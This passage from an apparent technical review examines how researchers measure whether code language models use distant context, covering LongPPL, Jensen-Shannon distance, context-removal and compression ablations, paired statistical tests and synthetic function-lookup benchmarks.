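Fang and colleagues' alternative, LongPPL, is the method mentioned earlier that scores a model only on tokens that benefit from long context. To select them, the researchers compare a reference model *R*'s log-probability for each token given the full preceding text $l_i$ with its log-probability given only a recent stretch $s_i$:

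$$\text{LSD}(x_i) = \log P_R(x_i \mid l_i) - \log P_R(x_i \mid s_i)$$

LSD stands for long-short difference. The set of key tokens is

$$\mathcal{K} = \{\, i : \text{LSD}(x_i) > 2 \ \text{ and } \ \log P_R(x_i \mid l_i) > -2 \,\}$$

and the score of the model *M* under test is its perplexity on those tokens, with the full text available:

$$\text{LongPPL}(M) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{|\mathcal{K}|}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{K}}\log P_M(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

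The first condition requires the full text to make the token at least 7.4 times as likely as recent code alone does. The second requires a probability above 0.135 with the full text, which excludes tokens that stay hard to predict. If the reference model gives `to_cents` a probability of 0.05 from recent code and 0.90 from the whole file, LSD is 2.9 and the token qualifies. If the comment about rounding raises the probability from recent code to 0.15, the token cannot qualify, because even a probability of 1 from the whole file would be only 6.7 times as high. The model may still need the import to get the line right.

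In the main experiments, the recent stretch was 4,096 tokens, or roughly 400 lines of code, so an import 3,000 tokens back would count as recent. Like other comparisons that remove all the distant text at once, this one cannot separate the effect of an import from that of similar code.

On the government reports, LongPPL had a correlation of −0.96 with LongBench scores. Some models also ranked differently under LongPPL than under ordinary perplexity. CLEX-7B, for example, had a better ordinary perplexity than Qwen2-7B (4.13 against 4.97) but a worse LongPPL (3.70 against 2.99). As the reference model that selects the key tokens, Llama-3.1-8B worked about as well as a model with 72 billion parameters. When each model selected its own key tokens, however, LongPPL no longer distinguished their long-context abilities. The detailed results cover only nine models, so the correlation is limited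 evidence.

LongPPL is hard to apply to code completion because target lines are short. CrossCodeEval's Python references average 13 tokens, and perhaps one or two name the distant function. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* found that texts with fewer than 10 key tokens often gave unstable scores, some extremely large, and excluded those texts. A code benchmark would need to pool the key tokens from many lines.

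Better LongPPL on prose also does not guarantee better code completion. In the context-denoising study, training on books improved the LongPPL of Llama-3.1-8B-Base on government reports from 3.22 to 2.10, but the model's LongBench-E code score rose only from 69.32 to 69.44. Its scores on questions about several documents did not improve either, so the problem was not limited to code.

Researchers have applied the selection step to code. Paul, Helm and colleagues (2026), in *OctoLong*, counted tokens with an LSD above 2 in the last 8,000 tokens of long training texts, without the second condition. Depending on the token's position, the recent stretch was between 2,000 and 10,000 tokens. They found these shares:

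| Text | Key tokens |
|---|---|
| Books | 0.87% |
| Code from a single repository | 1.82% |
| Code with definitions from other repositories added | 6.8–7.1% |

Key tokens were thus twice as common in code from a single repository as in books, but they still made up less than 2 percent of the code's tokens. At that rate, a 13-token line would contain 0.24 key tokens on average, so at most about a quarter of such lines could contain any. The share would be lower if key tokens cluster, as they would when a function name spans several tokens. This is only a rough guide to the benchmarks, which use different code.

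The share in the last row is much higher partly because Paul and colleagues built these texts by tracing function calls and placing the definitions before the code that uses them. The texts also had more room for distant dependencies because they were far longer, with a median of over 140,000 tokens, compared with 4,879 for the single-repository code.

### Comparing whole predictions

LongPPL's selection step requires the correct next token. Vakilian and colleagues avoid this by comparing all the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next tokens, once with the full text and once with only the last 32 tokens. If *p* and *q* are the two sets of probabilities and *m* is their average, the Jensen-Shannon distance between them is

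$$\text{JSD}(p, q) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(q \,\|\, m)}, \qquad \text{KL}(p \,\|\, m) = \sum_t p_t \log\frac{p_t}{m_t}$$

This is the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence. It is 0 when the two predictions are identical and grows as they move apart.

Suppose that from the last 32 tokens a model gives `round` a probability of 0.80, `to_cents` 0.05 and some third name 0.15. With the whole file, it gives `round` 0.05, `to_cents` 0.90 and the third name 0.05. The distance is about 0.67 with natural logarithms, above the 0.6 that the researchers use as their threshold for needing long context. (They also discard the least likely tokens first, a step left out here.)

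The distance would be just as large if `round` and `to_cents` swapped probabilities. It shows that earlier text changed the prediction, but not whether the prediction improved. The 32-token limit also covers only about three lines of code, so a variable defined five lines above the target can produce a large distance without any distant dependency.

Vakilian and colleagues checked the measure against LSD-based labels, using government reports and Reddit stories. At the 0.6 threshold, the measure flagged 80 to 90 percent of the cases labeled as needing long context and wrongly flagged fewer than 5 to 10 percent of the others. But cases that need long context are rare, so false alarms can make up a large share of the flagged cases. In one test with a slightly lower threshold, only 30 percent of the flagged cases had the long-context label.

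The finding that 96 tokens are usually enough also depends on how success is defined. Given that much text from government reports, Llama-3-8B confidently predicted the right token at 75 percent of the sampled positions, but its probabilities for all tokens were close to those it gave with the full text at only 36 percent.

The researchers used the Jensen-Shannon distance only on prose and artificial retrieval tasks. For code, they measured how much context three models needed to predict the right token, using Python files from the Long Code Completion benchmark and contexts of 6,000 to 7,000 tokens. The results for all three models were steeply skewed towards short contexts, as they were on prose. This is consistent with the small losses that LongCoder and Code Llama showed with shorter prompts, but the measurement covers single tokens, not whole lines.

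## What happens when distant context is removed

LongCoder's 512-token ablation and the token-level measurements on LCC both suggest that nearby code is usually enough. The strongest evidence against that view comes from *LongCodeZip* (October 2025), which reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's exact match (EM) on long LCC files drops from 41.2 with the full prompt to 14.2 with "no context". What this drop means depends on what the "no context" prompt still contained.

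### Four removal tests

In the invented billing file, line 4 imports `to_cents` and the target line calls it about 600 lines later. An experimenter could remove code from this prompt in four ways:

| Test | What happens to the billing prompt | What a lower score shows |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only the last *k* tokens | The import goes, along with all other distant code | Something before the cut-off helped |
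| Delete only the needed definition | Line 4 goes | Line 4 helped, and nothing else fully replaced it |
| Replace the definition with unrelated code of equal length | Another import takes the place of line 4 | The same, with length and positions held constant |
| Keep the definition and delete the rest | Line 4 and the nearby context stay | Some of the other code helped too |

The first test is the easiest to run because it doesn't require identifying which code matters. The second does, and it can miss a real dependency if another call to `to_cents` in the file reveals the name. Deleting the import also makes the file slightly unusual, since it may still call a function it never imports.

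A replacement such as `from ledger.storage import save_draft` avoids shifting the rest of the file, but it might make the model more likely to call `save_draft`. Trying several replacements would show whether the result depends on which one is used. In the fourth test, a correct answer shows that the import and the nearby context are sufficient. But deleting everything in between brings the import closer, so a correct answer does not show that the model could find it 6,000 tokens back. Replacing the deleted text with neutral filler would preserve the distance.

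*Can Vision-Language Models Handle Long-Context Code?* describes a Java example from RepoBench-P in which the target line creates a `SingleCellSelection`. The original prompt includes the definition of that class. After a compression tool deleted the definition, the model used a different class, `SelectCellCommand`. The missing definition is a likely cause of the error, but the tool had also deleted other code. Restoring only the definition would show whether its absence was responsible.

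Plain truncation removes evidence that the model needs. It also shortens the prompt, which helps a model that performs poorly on long inputs, and removes distractors, such as an outdated helper named `to_pennies` that the model might have called by mistake. Suppose that, out of 100 lines, a model loses 12 correct ones because definitions are missing, but gains 4 because the prompt is shorter and 5 because the distractors are gone. The score falls by only 3 points, although 12 lines depended on the deleted code.

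### What stayed in the prompt

LongCodeZip tested its compression tool on 500 Python items from LCC, all with more than 5,000 tokens of context. Their contexts averaged 9,328 tokens, nearly three times the median length of LCC's Python prompts, so the items are not typical of LCC.

The paper describes "no context" as the task instruction without any context. By the paper's own description of the task, the instruction includes the unfinished code, so the model still has something to complete. *Can Vision-Language Models Handle Long-Context Code?*, which follows the same procedure, keeps the function being completed separate and counts only the code before it as context. In the billing file, the model would still see the first line of `close_invoice` and its comment. It would lose the import and `close_credit_note`, even if `close_credit_note` sat directly above `close_invoice`.

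The paper's memory figures indicate how little code remained in the prompt once the context was removed. Generating an answer with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B took 3.48 GB of memory beyond the model itself with the full context, 1.13 GB with retrieved functions and 0.06 GB with no context. Memory is almost proportional to prompt length in the paper's other conditions, so 0.06 GB would correspond to roughly 160 tokens, or about 16 lines.

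These are the EM scores. The three shortened versions kept between a sixth and a third of the context:

| Context before the current function | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Seed-Coder-8B | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 34.4 | 31.8 | 40.2 | 40.8 | 41.2 |
| None | 13.2 | 9.6 | 13.6 | 14.0 | 14.2 |
| Random lines | 21.2 | 12.4 | 21.2 | 21.8 | 22.2 |
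| Functions retrieved by similarity | 30.8 | 26.0 | 35.0 | 36.0 | 36.8 |
| Code chosen by LongCodeZip | 35.4 | 32.4 | 37.4 | 38.8 | 40.2 |

Every model lost between 62 and 70 percent of its exact matches when the earlier code disappeared.

The last two columns, for Claude and GPT-4o, need caution, however. In ten of the paper's twelve conditions, Claude's edit similarity (ES) is 1.05 times Seed-Coder's, to within 0.01 points. In the same ten conditions, GPT-4o's is 1.025 or 1.026 times Seed-Coder's. The ratio between Seed-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder varies from 0.99 to 1.04. Separate runs of different models would be very unlikely to produce such constant ratios, so the three open models, which show the same large drop, are the safer evidence.

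On these items, the unfinished function alone is rarely enough. This is consistent with LongCoder's small loss, because LongCoder kept 512 tokens, which usually include some neighbouring functions. The files here are also longer, and the models are better at using context. Rerunning the 500 items with the last 512 tokens, and then with the last 2,000, would show how much of the loss comes from removing distant code. The paper's comparisons include neither run, so an unknown part of Claude's 27-point loss may come from removing the function just above the current one.

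### Dependencies or similar code?

One of the paper's ablations rules out two simple explanations. Using Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and prompts of nearly equal length, the researchers changed how they chose which functions to keep:

| How functions were chosen | EM |
|---|---|
| No functions kept | 9.6 |
| At random | 11.5 |
| By similarity to the unfinished function | 25.2 |
| By LongCodeZip's perplexity score | 32.4 |

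The model needed particular pieces of code. Random functions from the same file added only about 2 points, even though they show the file's general style and make the prompt just as long. They should also help a model recognise a file it saw in training, so memory of the file probably does not explain the gain from the full context either.

Those pieces could be definitions or similar code, and most of the evidence points to similar code. In the main comparison, retrieving functions that resemble the unfinished one recovered 74 to 84 percent of the lost exact matches. This search does not trace imports or calls, though it can find a definition by chance when the names are alike. The retrieved functions may also call the same helpers as the unfinished one, which gives the model the helpers' names without their definitions.

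LongCodeZip's makers wanted to go beyond resemblance. They give the example of a function called `train_model` that needs settings from a `Config` class, which looks nothing like it. Their tool scores each piece of context *c* by how much it lowers the perplexity of the instruction *q*, which includes the unfinished function:

$$\text{AMI}(c, q) = \text{PPL}(q) - \text{PPL}(q \mid c)$$

A `Config` class can score well on this measure, but so can a near-copy of the unfinished function. In the billing file, the model would predict the opening of `close_invoice` much more easily after reading `close_credit_note` than after reading the import. According to the paper's case study, the blocks its tool kept closely match the code to be completed. That description fits similar code better than definitions, although it is only one example. The 7-point advantage over similarity ranking could come from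 either definitions or similar code.

Random lines recovered 8 of Claude's 27 lost points and 3 of Qwen's 22. Scattered lines can contain an import, part of a similar function or an earlier call with the right name, so this result does not distinguish between the explanations. A cleaner experiment would use the items that need earlier code, deleting only the definition in one run and only the similar functions in another.

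### Later compression papers

Two 2026 papers report the same baselines. One, *SWE-Pruner* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), presents a small model that deletes irrelevant lines from the code a programming assistant reads. With Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on LCC, the paper reports an EM of 40.5 with the full context, 13.5 with no context, 30.5 with retrieved functions and 31.5 with the pruning model.

This repeat is useful but not independent, because two of its authors also worked on LongCodeZip. Its full-context score is 8.7 points higher than the earlier paper's, although both papers describe using the same model and the same kind of items. The number of items may differ. All of the EM scores are multiples of 0.5, which fits a sample of 200 but not 500, since 40.5 percent of 500 items would be 202.5 correct lines. Even so, the model again lost two thirds of its exact matches.

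*Context Pruning for Coding Agents via Multi-Rubric Latent Reasoning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces LaMR, a tool that scored 35.5 EM with the context cut to less than a quarter and 34.5 with about a ninth of it. The baseline scores, including SWE-Pruner's, are identical to those in the earlier paper, so they do not count as a second measurement.

LaMR scores each line of code twice, once for relevance to the task and once for dependency support. The second score favours imports, definitions and other lines that the rest of the code needs. Running LCC without that score would help show whether dependencies matter there, but the ablations of the two scores used other tasks. On questions about large codebases, a version with only the relevance score was 5.0 points less accurate under the looser length limit and 1.5 points less under the stricter one.

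In one LCC comparison, LongCodeZip chose the functions and another tool then pruned their lines. The EM was 34.5 with LaMR, which scores dependencies separately, and 13.0 with SWE-Pruner, which does not. This gap may not show the value of scoring dependencies, because SWE-Pruner may have worked badly in this combination. Its 13.0 is slightly below the no-context score, and it reached 31.0 in the main comparison.

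A third paper shows why a score on a shortened prompt needs baselines from the same model. In *Can Vision-Language Models Handle Long-Context Code?*, Qwen3-8B scored 10.6 EM on the 500 long items when LongCodeZip kept half of the context, close to Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's score with no context. Without LCC scores for Qwen3-8B with full context and with none, we cannot tell whether it failed to use the code or answered in the wrong form. The no-context scores in all these papers come from models released in 2025 or earlier, so they do not establish how much the newest models lose when context is removed.

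### Removing only the distractors

*LooGLE v2* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) truncated prompts in the middle, as LongBench does, for questions about legal cases, company reports, games and code repositories. Scores rose as more of the middle was kept, so it contained useful evidence. This result cannot show how well a model handles length, because the longer prompts also contained more of that evidence.

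Arjmandi (2026), in *Distractor-Aware Truncation*, separates the effects better by shortening the same prompts in two ways. The naive method keeps a fraction α of a prompt *x* of length *L*, half from each end:

$$x_{\alpha}^{\text{naive}} = \text{head}(x, \lfloor \alpha L/2 \rfloor) \,\|\, \text{tail}(x, \lceil \alpha L/2 \rceil)$$

The distractor-aware method first marks the signal, meaning the text that is enough to determine the answer, and then deletes only from the remaining text. Arjmandi used the structure of each benchmark to mark the signal and checked the result against the known answers.

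The two main benchmarks were BABILong, which scatters short facts about people and objects through passages from books, and GraphWalks, which lists the links in a network and asks what a search from one point would reach. The table shows the change in score, on a 0 to 100 scale, when the target length fell to 25 percent:

| Model | BABILong: middle removed | BABILong: distractors removed | GraphWalks: middle removed | GraphWalks: distractors removed |
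|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −13.8 | +8.3 | −35.2 | +8.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −17.5 | +10.4 | −42.7 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −43.3 | +0.8 | −40.7 | −4.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | −61.3 | +1.7 | −39.7 | +4.0 |

Removing the middle of the context, the naive method, made every model much worse. Removing distractors did no significant harm on either benchmark, and it significantly helped Haiku and Sonnet on BABILong. At 25 percent, the naive method preserved the facts in fewer than 1 percent of BABILong items and the needed part of the network in 26 percent of GraphWalks items. The naive scores therefore mostly measure how often the cut left in the information needed to answer.

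The two methods did not always shorten prompts equally, though. A quarter of the BABILong items contain only facts and no book passages, so the distractor-aware method had almost nothing to delete. Opus's largest loss under the naive method, 80 points, was on a group of these items. Part of the difference between the methods therefore comes from comparing a shortened prompt with a nearly whole one. Even when only the supposed distractors were removed, Sonnet lost 11.2 points on MRCR v2, which asks a model to reproduce one particular reply from a long conversation.

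None of the benchmarks tests code completion. Arjmandi accepts any signal that keeps the question answerable, so if the method were applied to the billing file, either the import or an earlier call to `to_cents` would be enough. To test whether a model looks up definitions, an experimenter has to make one version that keeps only the import and another that keeps only the earlier call.

### Baseline ability and long-context ability

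A model can also score well on long inputs because it is good at the task at any length. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *100-LongBench*, built a benchmark of retrieval, question-answering and summarisation tasks to separate the two. They create inputs of a chosen length by mixing the document that matters with others and shuffling the order. A model's base ability is its average score on short inputs:

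$$\text{Base Ability} = \frac{S_{2k} + S_{4k} + S_{6k}}{3}$$

Here $S_{2k}$ is the score at 2,000 tokens, and so on. The long-context score at a greater length *l* is the relative change from that base:

$$LC_l = \frac{S_l - \text{Base Ability}}{\text{Base Ability}}$$

Models can rank very differently depending on whether they are compared by absolute score or by how much of their base ability they keep as inputs grow. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct scored higher than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in both base ability (59.1 versus 44.0) and average score at lengths from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens (40.7 versus 36.3). But Qwen's average was 31.1 percent below its base ability, compared with 17.4 percent for Llama.

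The formula would be misleading on LCC, where a model that reads only the last 50 lines might do equally well at every file length. Its long-context score would then be zero, far better than Llama's −17.4 percent. The metric works in 100-LongBench because the relevant document can be anywhere in the input. In code completion, the metric would need target lines that depend on distant code, with the same lines tested at each length.

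Yang and colleagues also discard questions that a model can answer without any document. CrossCodeEval similarly discarded items that a small model solved from the current file. The code items left after such filtering may still depend on similar code instead of a definition.

### A paired example

Suppose an experimenter runs 100 items twice, first with the full prompt and then with the needed definition replaced by unrelated code of equal length:

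| | Correct without the definition | Wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct with the definition** | 46 | 14 |
| **Wrong with it** | 4 | 36 |

The model scores 60 with the definition and 50 without it. Those two numbers are compatible with very different tables:

| Solved both ways | Only with the definition | Only without it | Never | Scores | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 0 | 40 | 60 and 50 | 0.002 |
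| 46 | 14 | 4 | 36 | 60 and 50 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 50 | 40 | 0 | 60 and 50 | 0.34 |

In the first row the edit changed the outcome on 10 items, and in the last row on 90.

The *p*-values come from McNemar's test, which ignores the items whose outcome stayed the same. If the definition made no difference overall, each of the 18 changed items in the example would be equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4 is

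$$p = 2 \sum_{i=14}^{18} \binom{18}{i} \frac{1}{2^{18}} \approx 0.03$$

so the drop is unlikely to be luck. A 95 percent confidence interval for it runs from about 2 to 18 points. A test that treated the two runs as separate groups of 100 items would give a *p*-value of about 0.15 and miss the effect, because it would not use the fact that both runs contain the same items.

The test does not establish that 14 items depend on the definition. The 46 items the model solved both with and without the definition may include some where it normally reads the definition but can fall back on an earlier call. The 36 items it never solved provide no evidence, and some of the 18 changes may be due to chance.

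Suppose 16 of the 100 items are borderline, with a 50 percent chance of success whether or not the definition is present. On average, the model will complete 4 of them correctly in both runs, 4 only with the definition, 4 only without it and 4 in neither. Chance would then account for all 4 items in the "only without" group and 4 of the 14 in the "only with" group. About 10 real dependencies would remain, but one run of each version is not enough to identify them.

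Running each item many times with and without the distant definition can show whether the definition affects a model's success rate. If the model completes an item correctly in 18 of 20 attempts with the definition and 1 of 20 without it, the estimated difference in success rate is 0.85, so the item tests use of the definition for that model. If it succeeds in 11 of 20 attempts with the definition and 9 of 20 without it, the estimated difference is 0.10, which is smaller than its standard error of about 0.16, so the item may not test use of the definition.

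A model's scores can still vary between runs when its temperature is set to zero, which should make it always choose the most likely next token. In Arjmandi's study, both methods start from the same full prompts, so their scores at 100 percent length should agree. But at temperature zero, Haiku scored 58.2 on the GraphWalks prompts in one set of runs and 53.8 in the other. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 did not accept a temperature of zero.

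Any edit to the prompt can change the output, and repeated sampling does not show whether that caused the result. The experimenter therefore also needs an irrelevant edit as a control, such as replacing an unneeded import of the same length. If that edit also produces a split of about 14 to 4, the original result is not evidence that the model used the definition.

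## Synthetic tasks that control the distance

Deleting code from a real file changes several things at once, and a call elsewhere in the file may still reveal the missing name. An experimenter who writes the whole prompt can include the needed definition exactly once and place it at any distance from the target line. Assogba and Ren at Apple built their retrieval tasks this way, with prompts of up to 8,000 tokens.

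### Four retrieval tasks

Each prompt is a series of short Python functions followed by an unfinished assertion, a statement that checks whether two values are equal. The model has to fill in the value that one of the functions, the key function, returns. These are the four versions, with shortened names and no filler:

```python
# One step
def tavo_31(): return "hqzmwotrkb"
assert tavo_31() ==

# Two steps
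def pelu_77(): return "hqzmwotrkb"
def tavo_31(): return pelu_77()
assert tavo_31() ==

# Three steps
def pelu_77(): return "hqzmwotrkb"
def riko_58(): return pelu_77()
def tavo_31(): return riko_58()
assert tavo_31() ==

# Concatenation
def pelu_77(): return "hqzmwotrkb"
def riko_58(): return "ucyxnadjfe"
def tavo_31(): return pelu_77() + riko_58()
assert tavo_31() ==
```

The answer is `"hqzmwotrkb"` in the first three and the two strings joined together in the last.

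The model cannot answer from learned knowledge, because the names and strings are random. One name from the tests is `zcxjdz_309521_xcdgfp`, and each string is ten random lowercase letters, so there are about 141 trillion possible strings. No other code calls the key function, so the model cannot copy an earlier answer either. Without the function's definition, the model has practically no chance of answering correctly. Under the working definition given earlier, its success rate on the one-step task therefore directly measures its use of the distant definition, and no removal run is needed.

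Early on, Assogba and Ren found that models sometimes wrote `assert tavo_31() == tavo_31()`, which is true but requires no lookup. They stopped this by forcing the output to begin with a quotation mark. They couldn't do this with GPT-4o, so they put the opening quotation mark in the prompt.

A model could also solve the two-step and three-step tasks by picking the only random string in the prompt, without following any calls. To prevent this, the researchers added distractor functions made from the same templates. On the two-step task at 8,000 tokens, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B scored 100 with no distractors, 92.6 with one and 64.4 with five. Without distractors it scored 100 at every prompt length, so a test without them would not have revealed the model's difficulty.

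The rest of the prompt is filler, taken from a set of short programming exercises. For each key function, Assogba and Ren kept the filler and distractors fixed while varying the positions and order of the relevant functions, so two prompts can contain the same code and differ only in where those functions appear. They also measured the spread, which is the distance from the start of the first relevant function to the end of the last.

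### Reading the scores

The scores are more lenient than exact match. They give the percentage of prompts for which at least one of three attempts is correct, estimated from ten attempts. This matters because five distractors do not add five strings. In the two-step prompt that the paper prints in full, three of the distractors only call other functions, which leaves three random strings including the right one. A model that picked one of them at random each time would score

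$$1 - \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^3 \approx 70$$

percent. Models did not simply guess like this, since only about a fifth of their wrong answers were distractor strings. But a score of 60 or 70 on these tasks is weak evidence that a model followed the calls.

The wrong answers were usually wrong throughout. On average, they were 11 character edits away from a reference that is 11 characters long, including the closing quotation mark. Edit similarity would give such answers little credit, but it would give more to a completion with only one wrong function name.

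These are the scores with five distractors. All the models date from 2023 or 2024:

| Model | One step, 4K prompt | One step, 8K prompt | Two steps, 4K, string defined first | Two steps, 4K, key function first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 99.5 | 42.8 | 46.4 | 22.5 |
| StarCoder2-7B | 99.6 | 59.8 | 69.4 | 56.5 |
| StarCoderBase-1B | 96.7 | 97.0 | 49.7 | 33.9 |
| StarCoderBase-7B | 99.9 | 99.1 | 87.2 | 34.1 |
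| StarCoderBase-15.5B | 99.0 | 98.1 | 82.3 | 49.2 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 98.0 | 96.8 | 74.4 | 67.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.7 | 99.2 | 91.4 | 87.2 |
| GPT-4o | 99.9 | 99.4 | 98.6 | 93.6 |

### Definitions beyond the attention window

Six of the eight models found the string almost every time in the one-step task, in both 4K and 8K prompts. The other two, Mistral-7B and StarCoder2-7B, use sliding-window attention with a window of 4,096 tokens. They did as well as the others in 4K prompts, but in 8K prompts they failed when the definition was more than about 4,000 tokens from the assertion.

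In principle, such a model can still receive information from outside the window. A token halfway through the prompt can pick up information from earlier text, and a later token can read it from that token in the next layer. Mistral's developers put the theoretical reach of this relay at about 131,000 tokens. But the assertion that determines which string is needed comes last, so the tokens in the middle would have to pass on every string letter by letter. StarCoder2-7B scored 76.3 with no distractors and 59.8 with five. Its window covers only about half of the positions in an 8K prompt, so the score of 76.3 suggests that the relay sometimes worked when there was a single random string to carry.

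Assogba and Ren confirmed the cause by changing the size of Mistral's window. With a window of 2,048 tokens, the failures began when the definition was closer to the assertion. With 8,192 tokens, which covers the whole prompt, accuracy still began to fall once the definition was about 60 percent of the prompt's length away, but it did not fall to zero. So the model sometimes fails to use a definition even when it is inside the window.

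In the invented billing file, the import of `to_cents` is about 6,000 tokens before the target line. A model with a 4,096-token window would probably have trouble retrieving an arbitrary name from that distance. It might still produce `to_cents`, which is easier to relay than ten random letters and can be partly guessed from the comment about rounding.

### The order of definitions

The last two columns of the table compare prompts that contain the same functions in a different order. When the key function came first, it called a function that the prompt had not yet defined, which Assogba and Ren call a forward reference. This lowered StarCoderBase-7B's score from 87.2 to 34.1. GPT-4o lost 5 points at 4K and 12.3 points at 8K. At 8K its score fell from 96.2 to 83.9, which means that the share of prompts on which all three attempts failed rose from about 4 percent to 16 percent.

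A likely reason is that each token can draw only on the tokens before it. If the string comes first, the model can associate it with `tavo_31` when it reads that function, which leaves one lookup for the end. If the string comes later, the model must do both steps at the end. Assogba and Ren offer a similar explanation but did not test it. The effect has exceptions. On the three-step task at 8K, GPT-4o-mini scored 39.4 with no forward references and 56.3 with one.

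Spread had no simple effect either. It hardly affected the two GPT-4o models on the two-step task. Mistral, StarCoder2 and DeepSeek-Coder did well when the two functions were very close together or at opposite ends of the prompt, and worse at distances in between.

These results matter for completion benchmarks because benchmark makers choose the order of the code. RepoBench avoids forward references by putting the gold snippet before the file that uses it. A benchmark that left functions in their original order would include some forward references, since Python lets a function call another defined further down. A low score on those items could come from the order of the definitions as well as their distance.

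### Comments that shorten the chain

Assogba and Ren then tried to help the models by adding a comment above each function to say which functions it calls and which functions call it. In the three-step example, the function that holds the string would look like this:

```python
# This function is called by riko_58 and tavo_31
def pelu_77(): return "hqzmwotrkb"
```

The comments raised the eight models' average score from 46.9 to 76.8 on the three-step task and from 23.3 to 36.4 on concatenation. The paper reports improvements of up to threefold, but some were larger. For example, StarCoderBase-15.5B's score rose from 24.2 to 91.5 on three-step prompts with two forward references.

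However, the comments also make the task easier, because the name in the assertion, `tavo_31`, now appears directly above the string and the model can find the answer in one step. The detailed results fit this explanation. Comments that listed only the callers raised the three-step average to 74.2, while comments that listed only the called functions raised it to 55.3. Even a bare list of the callers' names gave 72.9. Adding such comments could be a simple way to improve completion tools, but the higher scores do not show that the models became better at following a chain of calls.

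### Copying a function and working out its result

Later models copy distant code reliably at these lengths. *Seed-Coder* (2025) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model found a planted piece of code every time in prompts of up to 32,000 tokens. In *Sense and Sensitivity* (2025), Štorek, Gupta and colleagues asked models to reproduce a function hidden among up to 80 unrelated ones, about 16,000 tokens in all. The six largest models, including GPT-4.1 from April 2025, were more than 95 percent accurate wherever the function appeared in the prompt.

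Štorek and colleagues then asked what a distant function would return. Their test, SemTrace, uses functions like this shortened example, where an input of 30 gives `[94, 25, 13]`:

```python
def f(x):
    out = [0, 0, 0]
    out[2] = x - 17
    out[0] = x + 64
    out[1] = x - 5
    return out
```

The numbers are random, so a model cannot recognise a familiar algorithm and skip the details. When the function was in the middle of the prompt, the typical large model lost up to 93 percent of its best accuracy. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, for example, fell by 53 percentage points.

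That figure overstates the decline in recall. The real functions fill lists of 4 to 10 numbers, and one mistake makes the whole answer wrong. With seven numbers, a model that gets each one right 98 percent of the time would be fully correct on 87 percent of items, while one that gets each right 80 percent of the time would be fully correct on only 21 percent. Štorek and colleagues also scored each number separately and describe a gradual decline. Two of the six models scored only 23 and 12 percent even when the prompt contained no other code.

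GPT-4.1 was the exception, with almost perfect scores at every position. The researchers argue that it had memorised two-digit arithmetic and only needed to copy the numbers and recall the sums. With four-digit numbers, its accuracy fell by up to 31 points when the function was in the middle. This drop shows a position effect but doesn't prove memorisation, because two-digit sums may be easy enough to do correctly from any part of the prompt.

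For code completion, copying is usually the more relevant skill. To write `to_cents(subtotal + tax)`, a model has to find the function's name and how to call it, without calculating what it returns.

### Assertions from real projects

*RepoReasoner* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) applied the unfinished-assertion task to real code. Each of its 858 items is a test function from one of 14 Python projects, with the expected value in an assertion hidden. The model is also given the files that the test runs. With up to 10,000 tokens of exactly these files, DeepSeek-R1 answered 69.1 percent correctly and GPT-4.1-mini 66.6 percent, with one attempt per item. All seven models in the study date from 2024 or 2025, so these scores are not a guide to the strongest models of late 2026.

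Tasks built from real projects again allow shortcuts, because a model may have seen a public test in training or may guess a likely value from the test alone. To check for memorisation, Wang and colleagues had a tool change the inputs and expected values. Every model scored 3 to 9 points lower on the new version. They attribute the loss to memorisation, but they also told the tool to make the test cases more complex, so harder questions may explain some of the loss.

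The study also checked 100 items by hand and concluded that they required knowledge of the repository. Running each model with only the test function would have measured whether it needed that knowledge. Both kinds of context in the study, retrieved files and the files that the test runs, include code from outside the test.

### What control costs

Assogba and Ren gave up realism to avoid these problems. Their tasks use function names like `zcxjdz_309521_xcdgfp` and chains of functions that only pass a string along, both of which are rare in real code. Models may do worse on such code because it is unlike their training data, and Assogba and Ren acknowledge that realistic names could raise the scores. The tasks also leave out branches, classes and helpers with several callers.

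The retrieval tasks may also be too easy because the assertion names the function to look up, and nothing else in the prompt could supply the answer. In the billing file, the model has to supply `to_cents` itself, so the target line doesn't name what to search for. The model could also write `round(subtotal + tax, 2)`, which looks normal. A model could pass every retrieval task and still write `round`, because nothing prompted it to check the imports.

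A high score therefore shows that a model can follow a distant reference, but not that it does so in ordinary completion. Failure on the one-step task is more informative, because a model that cannot copy a short string from beyond its window when prompted for it by function name is unlikely to use an unfamiliar helper's name from the same distance.

Success at one lookup is also weak evidence that a model can do work that depends on several files at once. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) says of context windows in general that a model may retrieve a fact from 128,000 tokens but have a much shorter useful range for a change that involves relationships among files.

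### Asking about code instead of completing it

Other benchmarks use direct questions about real code. *RepoQA* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2024) gives the model a description of a function, without its name or variable names, and the model must find the function in 16,000 tokens of code and write it out. The benchmark has 500 tasks in five programming languages. The best models of 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, already scored 90.6 percent.

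The functions appear at ten depths in the prompt, but each depth has different functions, so this test, unlike the Apple tasks, does not isolate the effect of position. To see whether comments helped, the researchers removed them and inserted numbered comment lines to keep the functions in place. Most of the leading models improved, but Gemini 1.5 Flash fell from 90.0 to 54.2 percent. In the failures they inspected, it often continued the line numbering instead of answering the question.

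Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) argue in *LONGCODEU* that completion and bug-fixing benchmarks test understanding and generation together, so a low score may come from weakness in either. This is a reason to prefer questions. Their benchmark has eight tasks, such as listing the functions in a file or finding the functions that a given function calls. It uses projects created after June 2024 and up to 128,000 tokens of code.

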